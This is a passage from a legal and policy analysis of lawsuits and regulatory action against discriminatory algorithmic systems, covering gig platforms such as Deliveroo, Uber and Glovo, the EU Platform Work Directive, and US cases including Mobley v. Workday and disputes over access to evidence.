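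In November 2024, the data protection authority went further than the government, finding that treating students differently on each of the three criteria without an objective justification was direct discrimination. Amnesty International criticises the authority for not explaining which protected characteristics were involved, and the criticism seems fair. Education level is not a protected characteristic in Dutch equal treatment law, although the human rights institute advised in August 2024 that there was reason to protect it in the supply of goods and services. A future defendant could easily exploit the disagreement between the regulator and the court over which kind of discrimination had taken place.

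### How much the lawsuits contributed

In the childcare and DUO affairs, discrimination came to light mainly through the press, parliament and regulators. Lawyers had suspected it or complained of harsh treatment years earlier, but they couldn't prove discrimination, and judges didn't ask for the evidence that would have settled the matter. When the Overijssel court finally ruled, it used research the minister had commissioned in response to press reports. Aleid Wolfsen, who heads the data protection authority, said in 2024 that judges should examine the role of algorithms even if nobody asks them to. That would have helped in the at least 11 cases in which DUO mentioned its profile, but not in cases where the judge didn't know the profile existed.

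Litigation still achieved things that the press and regulators had not. The SyRI judgment ended a system that neither had managed to stop, and the Central Appeals Tribunal then built on that judgment in GALOP II. The Overijssel judgment gave the minister a strong reason to cancel about 10,000 penalties, including those of people who had never sued. He might have cancelled them anyway, since his lawyers had already reached the same view, but such a decision is much easier to defend in parliament just after a court defeat.

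Four affairs are too few to support a general rule, and they leave out systems that nobody exposed. All four involved public bodies. Ministers have to answer questions in parliament, and a government can decide to pay 22,000 people who have not sued it. An employer or a delivery platform is under no such pressure, so the people it disadvantages depend more on the courts.

The government has been slow to apply the lessons of its court defeats to other cases. In 2023 an appeal court in The Hague ruled that the border police may not base identity checks on skin colour. The government concluded that the ruling applied only to that case and not to data-driven profiling, a reading that a commission has since criticised, according to NL Times. Official guidance is now stricter. Under the *Toetsingskader Risicoprofilering* (2025), a Dutch framework for assessing risk profiles, authorities should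 use profiling only when there is no alternative, and should carry out random checks if they doubt that a profile works. Random checks would also have given DUO a measure of how common abuse was among students its profile had not selected, which it lacked for 11 years.

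## What has litigation against gig platforms achieved?

Delivery riders and ride-hailing drivers sue far more often than job applicants or borrowers do. *The Role(s) Played by Trade Unions in Strategic Litigation* (Greville and Gauci, 2026) puts the number of court cases against platform companies over the last decade in the hundreds worldwide. Many are about whether the workers are employees or independent contractors. A smaller group challenges the software that ranks, pays and dismisses workers, and only a few of those allege discrimination.

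### Why platform workers sue more often

A rejected job applicant usually gets one decision from a hiring tool, while a delivery rider gets new decisions from the platform's software all the time and can see what happens after she misses a shift. Riders who wait outside the same restaurants can also compare phones. If 30 riders recorded their booking times and missed shifts for ten weeks, they would have 300 weekly observations of one system without inventing any CVs. Riders in Bologna worked out Deliveroo's ranking in roughly this way, according to Fassina (2021), *L’algoritmo Franck, cieco ma non troppo*. Fassina heads the legal office of CGIL, the Italian union confederation that brought the case.

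The harm is also easy to notice, because a driver loses her income as soon as the platform blocks her account. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that nearly a third of the platform workers Human Rights Watch surveyed in Texas said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those workers were later cleared of wrongdoing.

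Greville and Gauci point out that a union, unlike an individual worker, can collect evidence from many workers, pay for a long case and attract press coverage. A platform also can't retaliate against a union by deactivating its account. But *Litigating the Algorithmic Boss in the EU* (Gaudio, 2024) cites research showing that unions tend to sue when a case serves a wider strategy, such as mobilising workers or strengthening their bargaining position. This may be one reason they have put more effort into employment status, which affects every worker on a platform, than into discrimination.

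### Deliveroo's ranking in Bologna

On 16 December 2019, three Bologna branches of CGIL unions asked the city's labour court to rule that Deliveroo's booking system was discriminatory. Riders called the algorithm behind it Frank. Each Monday they booked work sessions for the following week. The calendar opened at 11:00 for the riders with the best scores, at 15:00 for the next group and at 17:00 for everyone else, so riders with lower scores had to choose from the sessions that were left.

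Two figures, reliability and peak availability, determined the score. Reliability fell when a rider missed a session she had booked or cancelled it less than 24 hours in advance. Peak availability depended on how often she worked in the busiest hours, from 20:00 to 22:00 on Friday, Saturday and Sunday. The employers' organisation IOE explains that a rider who cancelled late because she was ill lost her place and had to build up her ranking again.

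Suppose a rider books 20 sessions, six of them at peak times, then joins a strike on Friday and Saturday evening and misses two peak sessions. If reliability is the share of booked sessions a rider works, hers falls from 100% to 90%, and her peak sessions fall from six to four. She could protect her reliability by cancelling more than 24 hours ahead, but her peak availability would still drop. Deliveroo never revealed the real formula, but one based on these two figures would very likely lower her ranking.

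The rule was the same for everyone, and the software had no information about union membership. The judge still found indirect discrimination because the system ignored the reason for an absence, so it treated riders who stayed away to strike the same as riders who simply didn't turn up. If 100 of 1,000 riders strike during sessions they have booked, all 100 lose points, while perhaps 50 of the other 900 miss a session that evening. It is clear without statistics that such a rule falls mainly on strikers. The unions could win without seeing the model because they already knew what behaviour it rewarded.

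Deliveroo protected a rider's score only when an injury kept her from consecutive sessions or the platform broke down. The judge concluded that the company could consider a rider's reasons when it wanted to, and had chosen not to for strikes, illness or childcare. Illness and childcare are closely connected with disability and sex, so the same argument could help claimants who have never been on strike.

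The court treated union activity as an expression of belief, which is an unusual basis for a discrimination claim. Italy's decree on equal treatment at work implements an EU directive that covers religion or belief. Purificato, in *Behind the Scenes of Deliveroo's Algorithm*, agrees that anti-discrimination law applies to union activity. But in *LF v SCRL* (2022) the EU's Court of Justice said that "belief" in the directive does not include trade union beliefs. Member states may still protect them, but unions elsewhere can't rely on the directive to win a case like the one in Bologna.

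Deliveroo objected that the unions had no standing and had not named one rider who had lost work by striking. The Italian decree lets unions sue over collective discrimination when the victims cannot be identified directly and immediately. This provision suited the case because the rule also affected riders who had stayed at work to protect their scores, and nobody could list them. The court held that the rule's potential to penalise strikers was enough.

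Once the unions had established a prima facie case, Deliveroo had to disprove discrimination. It couldn't prove that strikers came to no harm, because it had published only a general description of the scores and didn't show the court how the software calculated them. The burden of proof shifted to Deliveroo because the unions had first described the rule, which a rejected job applicant usually can't do.

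The court awarded the unions €50,000 and ordered Deliveroo to publish the decision on its website and in a national newspaper, but no rider received anything. Deliveroo had dropped the system on 2 November 2020, shortly before the final hearing, and argued unsuccessfully that this made the case pointless. The lawsuit may have hastened that change, but this is a guess. The company also objected, correctly, that nobody had proved an actual case of discrimination. The ruling explains convincingly why the rule disadvantaged strikers, but it doesn't establish how many of them lost bookings or how much they lost.

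A second Italian court took the same approach in Tribunale di Palermo (2023), where unions challenged how Foodinho, the Italian company behind the delivery app Glovo, scored its riders. The court held that a real potential to discriminate was enough for the unions to sue, without alleging a particular incident, and it found the scoring discriminatory.

### The face check at Uber Eats

The best-known British case concerned race. Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier in Oxford, delivered for Uber Eats, which asked couriers for selfies and used Microsoft software to compare them with the photo on file. In 2021 the company removed him from the app, telling him that his photos kept failing to match. He sued for indirect race discrimination, harassment and victimisation, with funding from his union and Britain's equality body, the Equality and Human Rights Commission.

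Unlike most rejected applicants, Manjang knew which check he had failed. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had also shown in 2018 that Microsoft's software misjudged the sex of darker-skinned people more often than that of lighter-skinned people. Their finding made his suspicion plausible but didn't prove it, because judging sex is a different task from checking whether two photos show the same person. To prove it, he would probably have needed the failure rates for Black and white couriers, which only Uber could calculate.

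In 2022 an employment tribunal refused Uber's request to throw the claim out early. The parties settled for an undisclosed sum in March 2024, before a full hearing. Manjang was by then working for Uber Eats again. Uber maintained that the face check had not caused him to lose access to his account. No judge has ruled on whether it did, or on whether the software worked worse for Black couriers.

### Uber and Ola in Amsterdam

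Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam, so drivers from several countries have sued there. In July 2020 four British drivers asked the district court for their data and an explanation of Uber's algorithms. According to DutchNews.nl (2020), their union alleged that Uber kept secret profiles that tagged drivers for arriving late, cancelling rides or having a bad attitude. Drivers brought two more cases, one against Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company, and one over accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud.

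The court decided all three cases on 11 March 2021. It ordered Ola to give drivers their fraud probability scores and earning profiles, and found that the penalties Ola's software deducted from their pay were automated decisions. The drivers got much less from Uber. The judges considered many of their requests too vague, and accepted that employees had been involved in the deactivations. They also held that the drivers hadn't shown that the software matching them with passengers affected them significantly, which is hard to show without knowing how the software works.

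In a more useful part of the Uber judgment, the judges rejected the company's argument that the requests were abusive because the drivers and their union wanted the data for other purposes, such as bargaining with Uber. The European Commission's proposed limits on abusive access requests would give platforms a better chance of winning this argument.

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed much of the earlier outcome. The drivers had asked about "batched matching", which pairs a group of nearby drivers with a group of passengers, "upfront pricing" and the calculation of average ratings, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. The court treated ride allocation, pricing, ratings and fraud scores as automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. It described human involvement in the fraud deactivations as little more than symbolic. The companies had to tell drivers the main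 criteria and the role these played in the decisions.

Both companies had pleaded trade secrecy, but the court held that they couldn't use it to withhold information relevant to explaining algorithmic decisions, according to *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) by Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions. The drivers still had no right to the algorithm itself. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* has since set the procedure for disputes over trade secrecy.

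The drivers won, but Uber did not give them their information promptly. In October 2023 the court found that Uber had failed to comply and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, equivalent to 146 days of delay at €4,000 a day, plus €4,000 for each further day. The drivers' lawsuits have also not produced a comparison between groups, and workers still see too little of the platforms' data processing to know what to ask for, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Netherlands* (2023).

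### Fines from regulators

Regulators have imposed much larger sums than courts have. In 2021 Italy's data protection authority fined Foodinho €2.6 million and Deliveroo €2.5 million, partly because they had not properly told riders how the algorithms worked. It also ordered Foodinho to prevent discriminatory use of customer ratings. In November 2024 it fined Foodinho another €5 million and banned it from checking riders' identity by facial recognition. That investigation came after a young rider was killed on a delivery in Florence and the company deactivated his account with a standard message.

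The Dutch authority has fined Uber three times after complaints from French drivers. It fined the company €10 million in 2023 over information given to drivers, €290 million in 2024 over data transfers outside the EU, and €824.99 million in August 2026. The French regulator CNIL, which helped with the third case, traces it in *Automated decisions* (2026) to a complaint that a human rights association filed in 2020 for more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority found that Uber had suspended drivers for suspected fraud, and suspended or permanently removed others for low ratings, without any human involvement.

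Uber is appealing. It says that fraud suspensions were usually brief, that a person always reviewed permanent removals, and that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021 (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). That figure covers one year of a five-year period and leaves out the fraud suspensions, so it doesn't show that the fine is excessive. Customer ratings may reflect prejudice about ethnicity or accent, so removing drivers for low scores could be indirect discrimination, but the reported findings don't address this. A Swiss digital rights group plans a class action to win compensation for the drivers, who receive nothing from the fine.

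### The claim over algorithmic pay

In September 2026 Worker Info Exchange, the campaign group behind the earlier Amsterdam cases, filed a collective action over how Uber sets pay and allocates work. The action covers drivers in the UK, the Netherlands, Belgium, France, Germany, Poland and Romania. Uber used to pay fixed rates for time and distance, but the group says the company now varies pay in real time using criteria that drivers neither know nor understand. The group is seeking compensation and an injunction.

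Oxera, a consultancy the group commissioned, estimated from drivers' data that dynamic pay had cut affected drivers' incomes by an average of £5,300 a year in the UK and €7,500 in the Netherlands, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay*. Uber's experts will dispute these figures. Drivers whose pay has fallen have more reason to share their data, and the court will want to know how Oxera dealt with that.

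The claim covers about 241,000 drivers, according to the Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm*. Drivers say Uber has offered the same job to different people at different rates. Uber denies tailoring offers to individual drivers' behaviour, although its chief executive spoke in 2023 of targeting trips to drivers based on their "behavioural patterns".

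The reported grounds all come from data protection law. But if Uber did pay people less when they were willing to accept less, groups with fewer other job options could earn less, which might be indirect discrimination. Pooled data could show whether they do. If drivers' average hourly pay had a standard deviation of £5, a comparison would need about 1,570 drivers from each of two ethnic groups to detect a gap of 50p an hour. That is less than 2% of the drivers the claim covers, though the organisers would have to ask drivers their ethnicity.

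### Which wins were about discrimination

The two Italian rulings are the only decisions described here in which a court found that a platform's software discriminated. Manjang's settlement may have compensated him for discrimination, but it did not establish that any had occurred. The Amsterdam rulings and the fines concerned information and human involvement, so a platform could comply with all of them and still rank women or immigrants lower.

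Workers have won the most cases on employment status. Spain's Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that Glovo's riders were employees, and Spanish authorities are now seeking about €450 million from the company. The UK Supreme Court held in 2021 that Uber drivers were entitled to the minimum wage and paid holidays. But the Amsterdam Court of Appeal refused in January 2026 to classify all Uber drivers as employees, according to Eurofound's *Uber ruling* (2026).

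People easily confuse these categories. The charity Privacy International summarised the 2023 data rulings under the title *Dutch court rules Uber and Ola Cabs drivers are employees*, although the rulings did not find that they were. Employment status can still affect a discrimination claim where national law protects only employees. It did not block the claim in Bologna, because Italy had extended its anti-discrimination rules to self-employed riders in 2019.

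The sums at stake also give a campaign group that wants to change a platform's behaviour good reason to complain to a data protection authority, even if it suspects discrimination. Uber's latest fine is 16,500 times what the unions won in Bologna.

### The Platform Work Directive

The EU has turned several of the drivers' demands into legislation. The Platform Work Directive (Directive 2024/2831) presumes that a platform worker is an employee if the platform controls the work, unless the company proves otherwise. Its rules on algorithms also protect people who really are self-employed.

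By a worker's first working day, platforms must disclose in writing which automated systems they use, what data these process, and the main criteria for decisions and their relative importance. Workers' representatives and the authorities can get this information too. Under rules like these, the riders in Bologna wouldn't have had to work out the ranking themselves.

Only a person may suspend or close an account. Workers can demand an explanation of any decision that software makes or supports, so a platform cannot refuse on the grounds that a human was involved. If a worker asks for a review of a serious decision, the platform must reply within two weeks.

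The provision most relevant to discrimination requires platforms to evaluate, at least every two years, how automated decisions affect workers, including their equal treatment, and to share the results with workers' representatives. If platforms find a high risk of discrimination, they must change or stop the system. These evaluations could give a union the group comparison that GDPR requests don't provide. But platforms carry them out themselves and seldom know their workers' ethnicity. The directive also forbids platforms to use their automated systems to infer it, which protects workers but will make some inequalities harder to find.

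Courts must also be able to order a platform to disclose relevant evidence, including confidential information, with measures to protect that information. This power applies in proceedings about the directive's provisions. A rider who sues only under discrimination law may therefore have to add a claim under the directive to get such an order.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write all this into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time (Haász 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*). Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of it, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws on platform workers' employment status. Simet and Bacciarelli write that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. Unions warn that some governments plan to use the new laws to weaken existing protection (Stawiska 2026, *Only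 four EU countries met the deadline*).

The delay matters because a worker can't normally enforce an unimplemented directive against a private company. National judges must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but a German rider who wants to know how a platform ranks her will still have to rely mainly on the GDPR. Even where the new rules apply, somebody has to use them. *Negotiating the Algorithm* (2025), a manual from the European Trade Union Confederation, advises unions to build their own data teams, or to share one with other unions if they can't afford it.

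## What happens when an American case gets past the first stage?

European law gave riders and drivers some information before anyone had to prove discrimination. American federal law gives a rejected job applicant no general right to see her data. It gives her a stronger right to information, but only after she has sued and a judge has let the case go ahead.

### Why the first ruling matters so much

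An American lawsuit starts with a complaint, in which the claimant sets out what happened and why it was unlawful. The defendant usually asks the judge to dismiss it. At this stage the judge assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true and asks only whether they make a violation plausible. If they don't, the case ends. Otherwise discovery begins, and the claimant can demand documents and data and question the defendant's employees under oath.

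In the later stages of an age case, the claimant must show a significant disparate impact on older people, identify the practice responsible and show that it caused the impact. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California listed these requirements in *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). The employer can then defend itself by proving that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. Under Title VII, the claimant could still win by proving that a less discriminatory alternative existed, but the Supreme Court held in *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005) that age discrimination law has no such step. Suppose the invented employer's tool passed 30% of applicants under 40 and 20% of older ones because it preferred recent qualifications. The employer would win by proving that the preference was reasonable, even if another tool could have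 found equally good staff with a smaller gap.

Few cases about software get past the first stage. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) reviews disputes over AI and older automated systems and finds that access to evidence frequently determined whether a claim could proceed. When courts ordered disclosure and it revealed clear flaws, the defendants often settled. A defendant who wants to avoid both disclosure and a settlement therefore has good reason to fight hardest over the motion to dismiss.

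### A vendor as the employers' agent

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's recruitment software. All of them rejected him. In February 2023 he sued Workday, rather than the employers, for discrimination by race, age and disability. This was unusual because federal law mainly regulates employers, and Workday had never considered hiring him. Judge Lin dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 but let him rewrite it.

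The second version argued that Workday was the employers' agent because they had handed part of the hiring process, including rejections, to its software. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) explains that Mobley did not claim Workday was his prospective employer. In July 2024 Judge Lin found the agency argument plausible and allowed the disparate-impact claims to proceed, but she dismissed the intentional-discrimination claims.

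Mobley had no statistics at that point. According to Cen and colleagues, the judge relied on the speed and pattern of his rejections, one of which arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Any applicant could find a clue like that in her inbox, but it points to automation more than to discrimination, since a simple rule about work permits can also reject people in the middle of the night.

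The agent theory matters because one vendor serves many employers. A woman who sued only the hypothetical employer would at best get the results for its 10,000 applicants. A case against the vendor could cover all its customers, and a ruling could make it change the product for all of them.

### The age claim and the people who joined it

In May 2025 Judge Lin gave preliminary approval to a collective action on the age claim. People have to sign up to join a collective action, whereas an ordinary class action covers everyone in the group who doesn't opt out. Mobley's side also wants class actions on race, sex, age and disability.

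At this preliminary stage, the applicants needed only substantial allegations that a single policy affected them all. Workday argued that they should have to produce more evidence because discovery had already begun. Judge Lin rejected this argument, partly because it would let a company withhold important documents until it had won. Workday also argued that nobody belonged to the group, because its software doesn't recommend applicants. She pointed out that Workday's website advertised job recommendations and that one tool grades each applicant's match with a job as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low".

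Workday warned that the group might contain hundreds of millions of people. The judge replied that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice". In July 2025 she declined to cut workers from the collective, according to *Workday Can't Shrink Collective Action Alleging AI Hiring Bias* (Elletson, 2025). She also ordered Workday to name the customers that had used HiredScore AI, a tool Workday had added in 2024, according to People Matters' *Workday ordered to name customers who used AI hiring tech*.

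More than 15,000 people have joined, a very large number for an employment case. But even if only 100 million people were eligible, fewer than two in every 10,000 would have joined.

### The rulings of 2026

In January 2026 Workday argued that the Age Discrimination in Employment Act doesn't let job applicants, as opposed to employees, bring disparate-impact claims. The federal appeals courts for the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits had already taken that view. The charitable arm of AARP, an organisation for older Americans, asked to file a brief opposing Workday. According to Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* (2026), it argued that the Act protects "any individual", which must include applicants.

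Judge Lin ruled for the applicants on 6 March. HR Dive (2026) reports that she followed a 2017 decision by her own court and found the EEOC's longstanding reading of the Act persuasive. In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California, may therefore not consider the point until the trial court has finished. If it then sides with the other two circuits, more than 15,000 people will lose their age claims after years of litigation, whatever the evidence shows about the software.

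The March ruling also dismissed the disability claim of a cancer survivor with asthma, because her lawyers had alleged no facts about how Workday's products discriminated against disabled people. Three weeks later they filed a new version alleging that the tools used data such as employment gaps, medical leave and patterns consistent with treatment. On 22 June the judge let it proceed. The lawyers had to describe how the software might disadvantage her before they could find out whether it did, but a specific and plausible account of a proxy was enough. That should encourage claimants with similar gaps in their careers.

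In the same June ruling, according to Claims Journal, Judge Lin held that California's anti-discrimination law could protect people outside the state who applied for jobs elsewhere, because Workday allegedly took part in the unlawful conduct from its California headquarters. Workday had argued that the law didn't cover these applicants. Lin dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the proper procedure for adding it.

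### What the applicants got in discovery

Winning the early rulings gave the applicants the right to ask for evidence, but they have struggled to get the most useful kinds. According to Cen and colleagues, who reviewed the court filings, the applicants wanted the data Workday had used to test its Candidate Skills Match tool for bias. Workday answered that the tool was "an algorithm, not a model", so no such data existed. The applicants pointed to a fact sheet in which Workday said it had tested the tool statistically for impermissible bias, but the court accepted Workday's answer.

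Workday also had internal audits, which it refused to hand over because its lawyers had directed them. It argued that even the underlying data were protected, since a lawyer had chosen which fields to include. The judge ruled on 1 June 2026 that attorney-client privilege covered the bias-testing data, according to the case history in Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Later that month, Workday told Reuters that it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they don't harm protected groups. Companies have sound reasons to seek frank legal advice, but a vendor that routes its testing through lawyers can advertise that it tests for bias while applicants can't check the results.

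The most important records for a disparate-impact claim show who applied, what score each person received and who advanced. Workday said these records belonged to its customers, although they sat on Workday's servers. When the applicants sent demands to the customers, they were referred back to Workday. Workday offered the training data for its skills model, but that data shows what the model learned from, not how applicants were treated.

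The applicants' lawyers may have caused some of the delay. In January 2026 Judge Lin said the evidence suggested that they had been "asleep at the wheel". The lawyers disputed this and said that the AARP Foundation and others were in serious discussions about joining them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers in Workday AI Bias Suit Defend Delays, Seek Co-Counsel* (2026).

### Workday's defence

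Workday denies discriminating. It says its tools look only at job qualifications, that it doesn't train them to use or identify race, age or disability, and that its customers make the hiring decisions. These points alone wouldn't defeat a disparate-impact claim, because a tool can disadvantage a group through proxies, and the judge has accepted that taking part in a decision can be enough for liability.

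Workday's more dangerous arguments concern whether the applicants can sue together. On 10 November 2026 it opposed the class actions and asked the judge to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. The applicants challenge three features that compare CVs with job adverts, rank applications and find past applicants for recruiters. Workday says that two different companies built them using different data and that each customer decides whether to switch them on. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the people who joined.

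The last point is serious, because someone has no claim if no AI tool processed their application. But the applicants can't easily answer it when only Workday and its customers know which features were on for which job.

Workday also points out that the applicants' expert did not analyse age, since the data from discovery don't include it, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections. This is a serious weakness in an age case. Adding more people to the collective can't help show a disparity, because that requires a comparison with younger applicants, and everyone in the collective was 40 or over when they applied. Graduation dates on CVs might allow an estimate of age, but only for applicants who included them.

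A third argument is weaker. Applicants reported the same rejections or silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature as from nearly 500 that had not. Suppose older applicants get interviews from 5% of employers without the feature and 3.5% of those with it. If they sent one application to each, the 112 employers would offer about four interviews instead of about six, a difference that chance could easily produce. Reliably detecting the gap between 5% and 3.5% would take about 2,800 applications to each kind of employer.

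The hearing on both requests is set for 9 March 2027. The legal background is *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), in which the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue together because individual managers had decided their pay and promotion. The Court also said that a biased test used on every applicant would be different. Software could therefore make group claims easier than they were against human managers, if applicants can show that the same tool affected them all. Workday is emphasizing customer choice to try to make the case look more like *Wal-Mart*. If it succeeds, each person in the age collective will have to sue separately, which few could afford.

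### Five other American cases

The EEOC needed far less evidence against iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company. The agency alleged that the company's software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. One applicant discovered this when she reapplied with a later birth date and otherwise identical details and was offered an interview. This was in effect a situation test with one pair of applications, which was enough to expose a fixed age limit. The company settled in 2023 for $365,000, without admitting wrongdoing. That came to less than $2,000 for each of the more than 200 people who had lost out.

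Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, sued the tenant-screening company SafeRent after a landlord turned her down because of her score. She had a housing voucher, so a public body would pay much of the rent. The lawsuit alleged that the score ignored vouchers and relied on credit history, which disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. SafeRent argued that landlords made the decisions, but in 2023 the judge let the main claims proceed. The company settled in 2024 for about $2.3 million, without admitting liability. It also agreed that for five years it would score voucher holders only with models that outside experts had validated. Because the case settled, no court decided whether the old score discriminated.

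In *Huskey v. State Farm*, two Black homeowners say the insurer's software subjects Black customers' claims to more scrutiny. A 2021 survey of about 800 State Farm customers found that Black customers were 39% more likely to have to send extra paperwork. In 2023 the judge found this, together with the alleged policy, enough to let the main claim proceed. Cen and colleagues report that the first phase of discovery produced about 14,700 pages and revealed nearly two dozen automated tools, but no data on individual insurance claims. State Farm then tried to move straight to the question of whether customers could sue as a class. The court refused in June 2025 and ordered a second phase of discovery. Like Workday, State Farm says employees use their own judgment on each claim, so statistics for the whole group can't show that the tools caused a disparity.

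The claimants against CoreLogic went through a full trial and lost. Its software had flagged a disabled man, Mikhail Arroyo, over a shoplifting charge that had already been dropped. The landlord had set the software to tell local staff only that it had found a record, so they couldn't see how trivial the charge was. Courts nevertheless held the landlord responsible for rejecting him. In 2026, eight years after the case began, a federal appeals court upheld CoreLogic's victory on housing discrimination because the company had not caused the rejection in the legal sense. CoreLogic had recorded race only for applicants whose names matched a criminal record, so no court order could have produced a comparison of all applicants by race.

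The claim in *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in California in January 2026, doesn't require a comparison between groups. The claimants say that Eightfold, a recruitment software company, gathered information about applicants from outside sources and used it to predict their likelihood of success. They argue that this makes it a credit-reporting agency under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*). If the court agrees, applicants should have been told about the reports and given a chance to correct them. For wilful violations, the Act also allows damages of $100 to $1,000 per person without proof of financial loss. As with an access request under the GDPR, though, each person would see only her own file. Arroyo also relied on this Act and won damages on one narrow point at trial, but the appeals court reversed the award.

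### The circular demand for evidence

Cen and colleagues identify a pattern in many such disputes. A claimant asks for access to a system, and the defendant replies that she hasn't shown why she needs it, which she could do only with the information she is asking for. If she does give a reason, the defendant can still refuse by citing trade secrets, users' privacy or the cost of producing the material. Cen and colleagues call this the privatisation of proof, meaning that a private party controls the evidence and can demand a justification that the claimant can't give without it.

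They list seven things that developers and deployers usually have and claimants lack: the model, the data, internal documents, records of how the system behaved in use, expertise, computing power, and the software infrastructure for running tests. Debates about access usually concentrate on the model and data, but a claimant who receives a model and can't afford to run it gains little. One kind of access can also replace another. For example, good documents and enough computing power to test a system may make up for not seeing its code.

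Their most systematic evidence comes from criminal cases involving TrueAllele, a program that estimates how likely it is that a person's DNA is in a mixed sample. Defendants asked for its source code in 24 cases, and courts refused in 21. Courts refused under every legal standard for scientific evidence that had produced more than one ruling.

Two cases show how far judges differ. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin court had sentenced a man to six years after considering, among other things, a secret algorithm's prediction that he would reoffend. The state's supreme court held that he had enough information because he could check the answers fed into the algorithm and see his scores. Instead of ordering disclosure, it required written warnings in future reports, including that the system was proprietary and that nobody had validated it for Wisconsin.

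In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey court ordered the release of TrueAllele's code under restrictions. The prosecution cited published studies as proof that the program worked, but its developer had co-written six of the seven that were peer-reviewed. The defence could also point to FST, a similar program whose code contained a flaw that no earlier study had revealed. Independent experts found it only after a judge in another case ordered the code's release. One successful request can therefore give later claimants the evidence they need, but they lose that benefit if the case settles before disclosure.

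The 21 refusals in 24 cases are a poor guide to how courts will treat discrimination claims. Criminal defendants wanted code to find errors, whereas a discrimination claimant mainly needs results broken down by group. Cen and colleagues also chose many of their other cases from their own knowledge, a casebook and news reports, so the collection can't be used to estimate how often courts refuse access in general. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), people with developmental disabilities in Idaho got the complete formula that had cut their care budgets, along with its training data. But they were suing a state agency and relied on the constitutional right to due process, which doesn't bind private employers.

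### A proposed test for access

Cen and colleagues propose that judges settle these disputes in three steps. The judge would first compare the information each side has. The claimant would get no more information if she could already prove her claim, or if she couldn't prove it even with everything the defendant has.

Next, the judge would work out the minimum access needed to reproduce the alleged harm. In a hiring case, this might mean running the tool and seeing the employer's instructions to it and an anonymised sample of applications. The judge would then divide the claimant's benefit from this access by the defendant's risk, and do the same for the access she requested. Her request would pass if its ratio were at least as high. Suppose the minimum access is worth $200,000 to her and carries an expected loss of $50,000 for the defendant, a ratio of 4. A request worth $300,000 with an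 expected loss of $60,000 has a ratio of 5 and would pass.

Finally, the defendant could offer a substitute, such as a secure testing environment or a neutral expert, if it served the claimant's purpose equally well and its ratio was no worse. A defendant that valued secrecy above everything could instead withhold the evidence and let the judge or jury draw an unfavourable conclusion from its absence.

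This test has the great advantage of guaranteeing some access to anyone who has a recognised claim but lacks the evidence. However, its calculation is flawed because Cen and colleagues measure the benefit of access by what it would cost the claimant to obtain the same access on her own. If a large model cost $100 million to reproduce and handing it over carried an expected loss of $5 million, the ratio would be 20 and the request would pass easily. Yet they expect requests for complete models to usually fail at this step. Judges would do better to ask how much each item would help prove the claim, although that is harder to express in dollars.

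The test could have helped the applicants in *Mobley*, but it could not have supplied people's ages if nobody had recorded them. No court has adopted the test, but judges could apply much of it under existing rules, which require them to weigh relevance against cost.

### The federal retreat and what remains

The EEOC supported Mobley in 2024, when Workday was trying to get the case dismissed. It relied on its own guidance about discrimination by hiring software, and later deleted that guidance. According to Bloomberg Law's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025), President Trump signed an executive order on 23 April 2025 directing the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. The order's stated reason was that disparate impact forces employers into racial balancing to avoid lawsuits.

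According to Mills, the legal opinion of 9 June 2026 against the EEOC's guidelines came from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The office's opinions bind federal agencies by convention, but judges can disagree with them. If judges followed this one, a claimant might need to name an equally effective alternative in her complaint, before discovery, when she knows least about the tool.

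The EEOC can still sue over an openly programmed age limit like iTutorGroup's, because that is intentional discrimination. Under Title VII, private claimants who rely on disparate impact must normally file a complaint with the EEOC before suing, even though the agency no longer brings such cases itself. Its change of policy may weaken private cases, because Judge Lin gave weight to the agency's longstanding view that age law protects applicants. If the EEOC abandons that view, an appeals court will have one less reason to agree with her.

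Several states have moved in the opposite direction. On 17 September 2026, the attorneys general of 14 states issued joint guidance that disparate-impact liability remains lawful and that they can enforce it under their own statutes. New York and New Jersey have written protections against disparate impact into their rules. Since October, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

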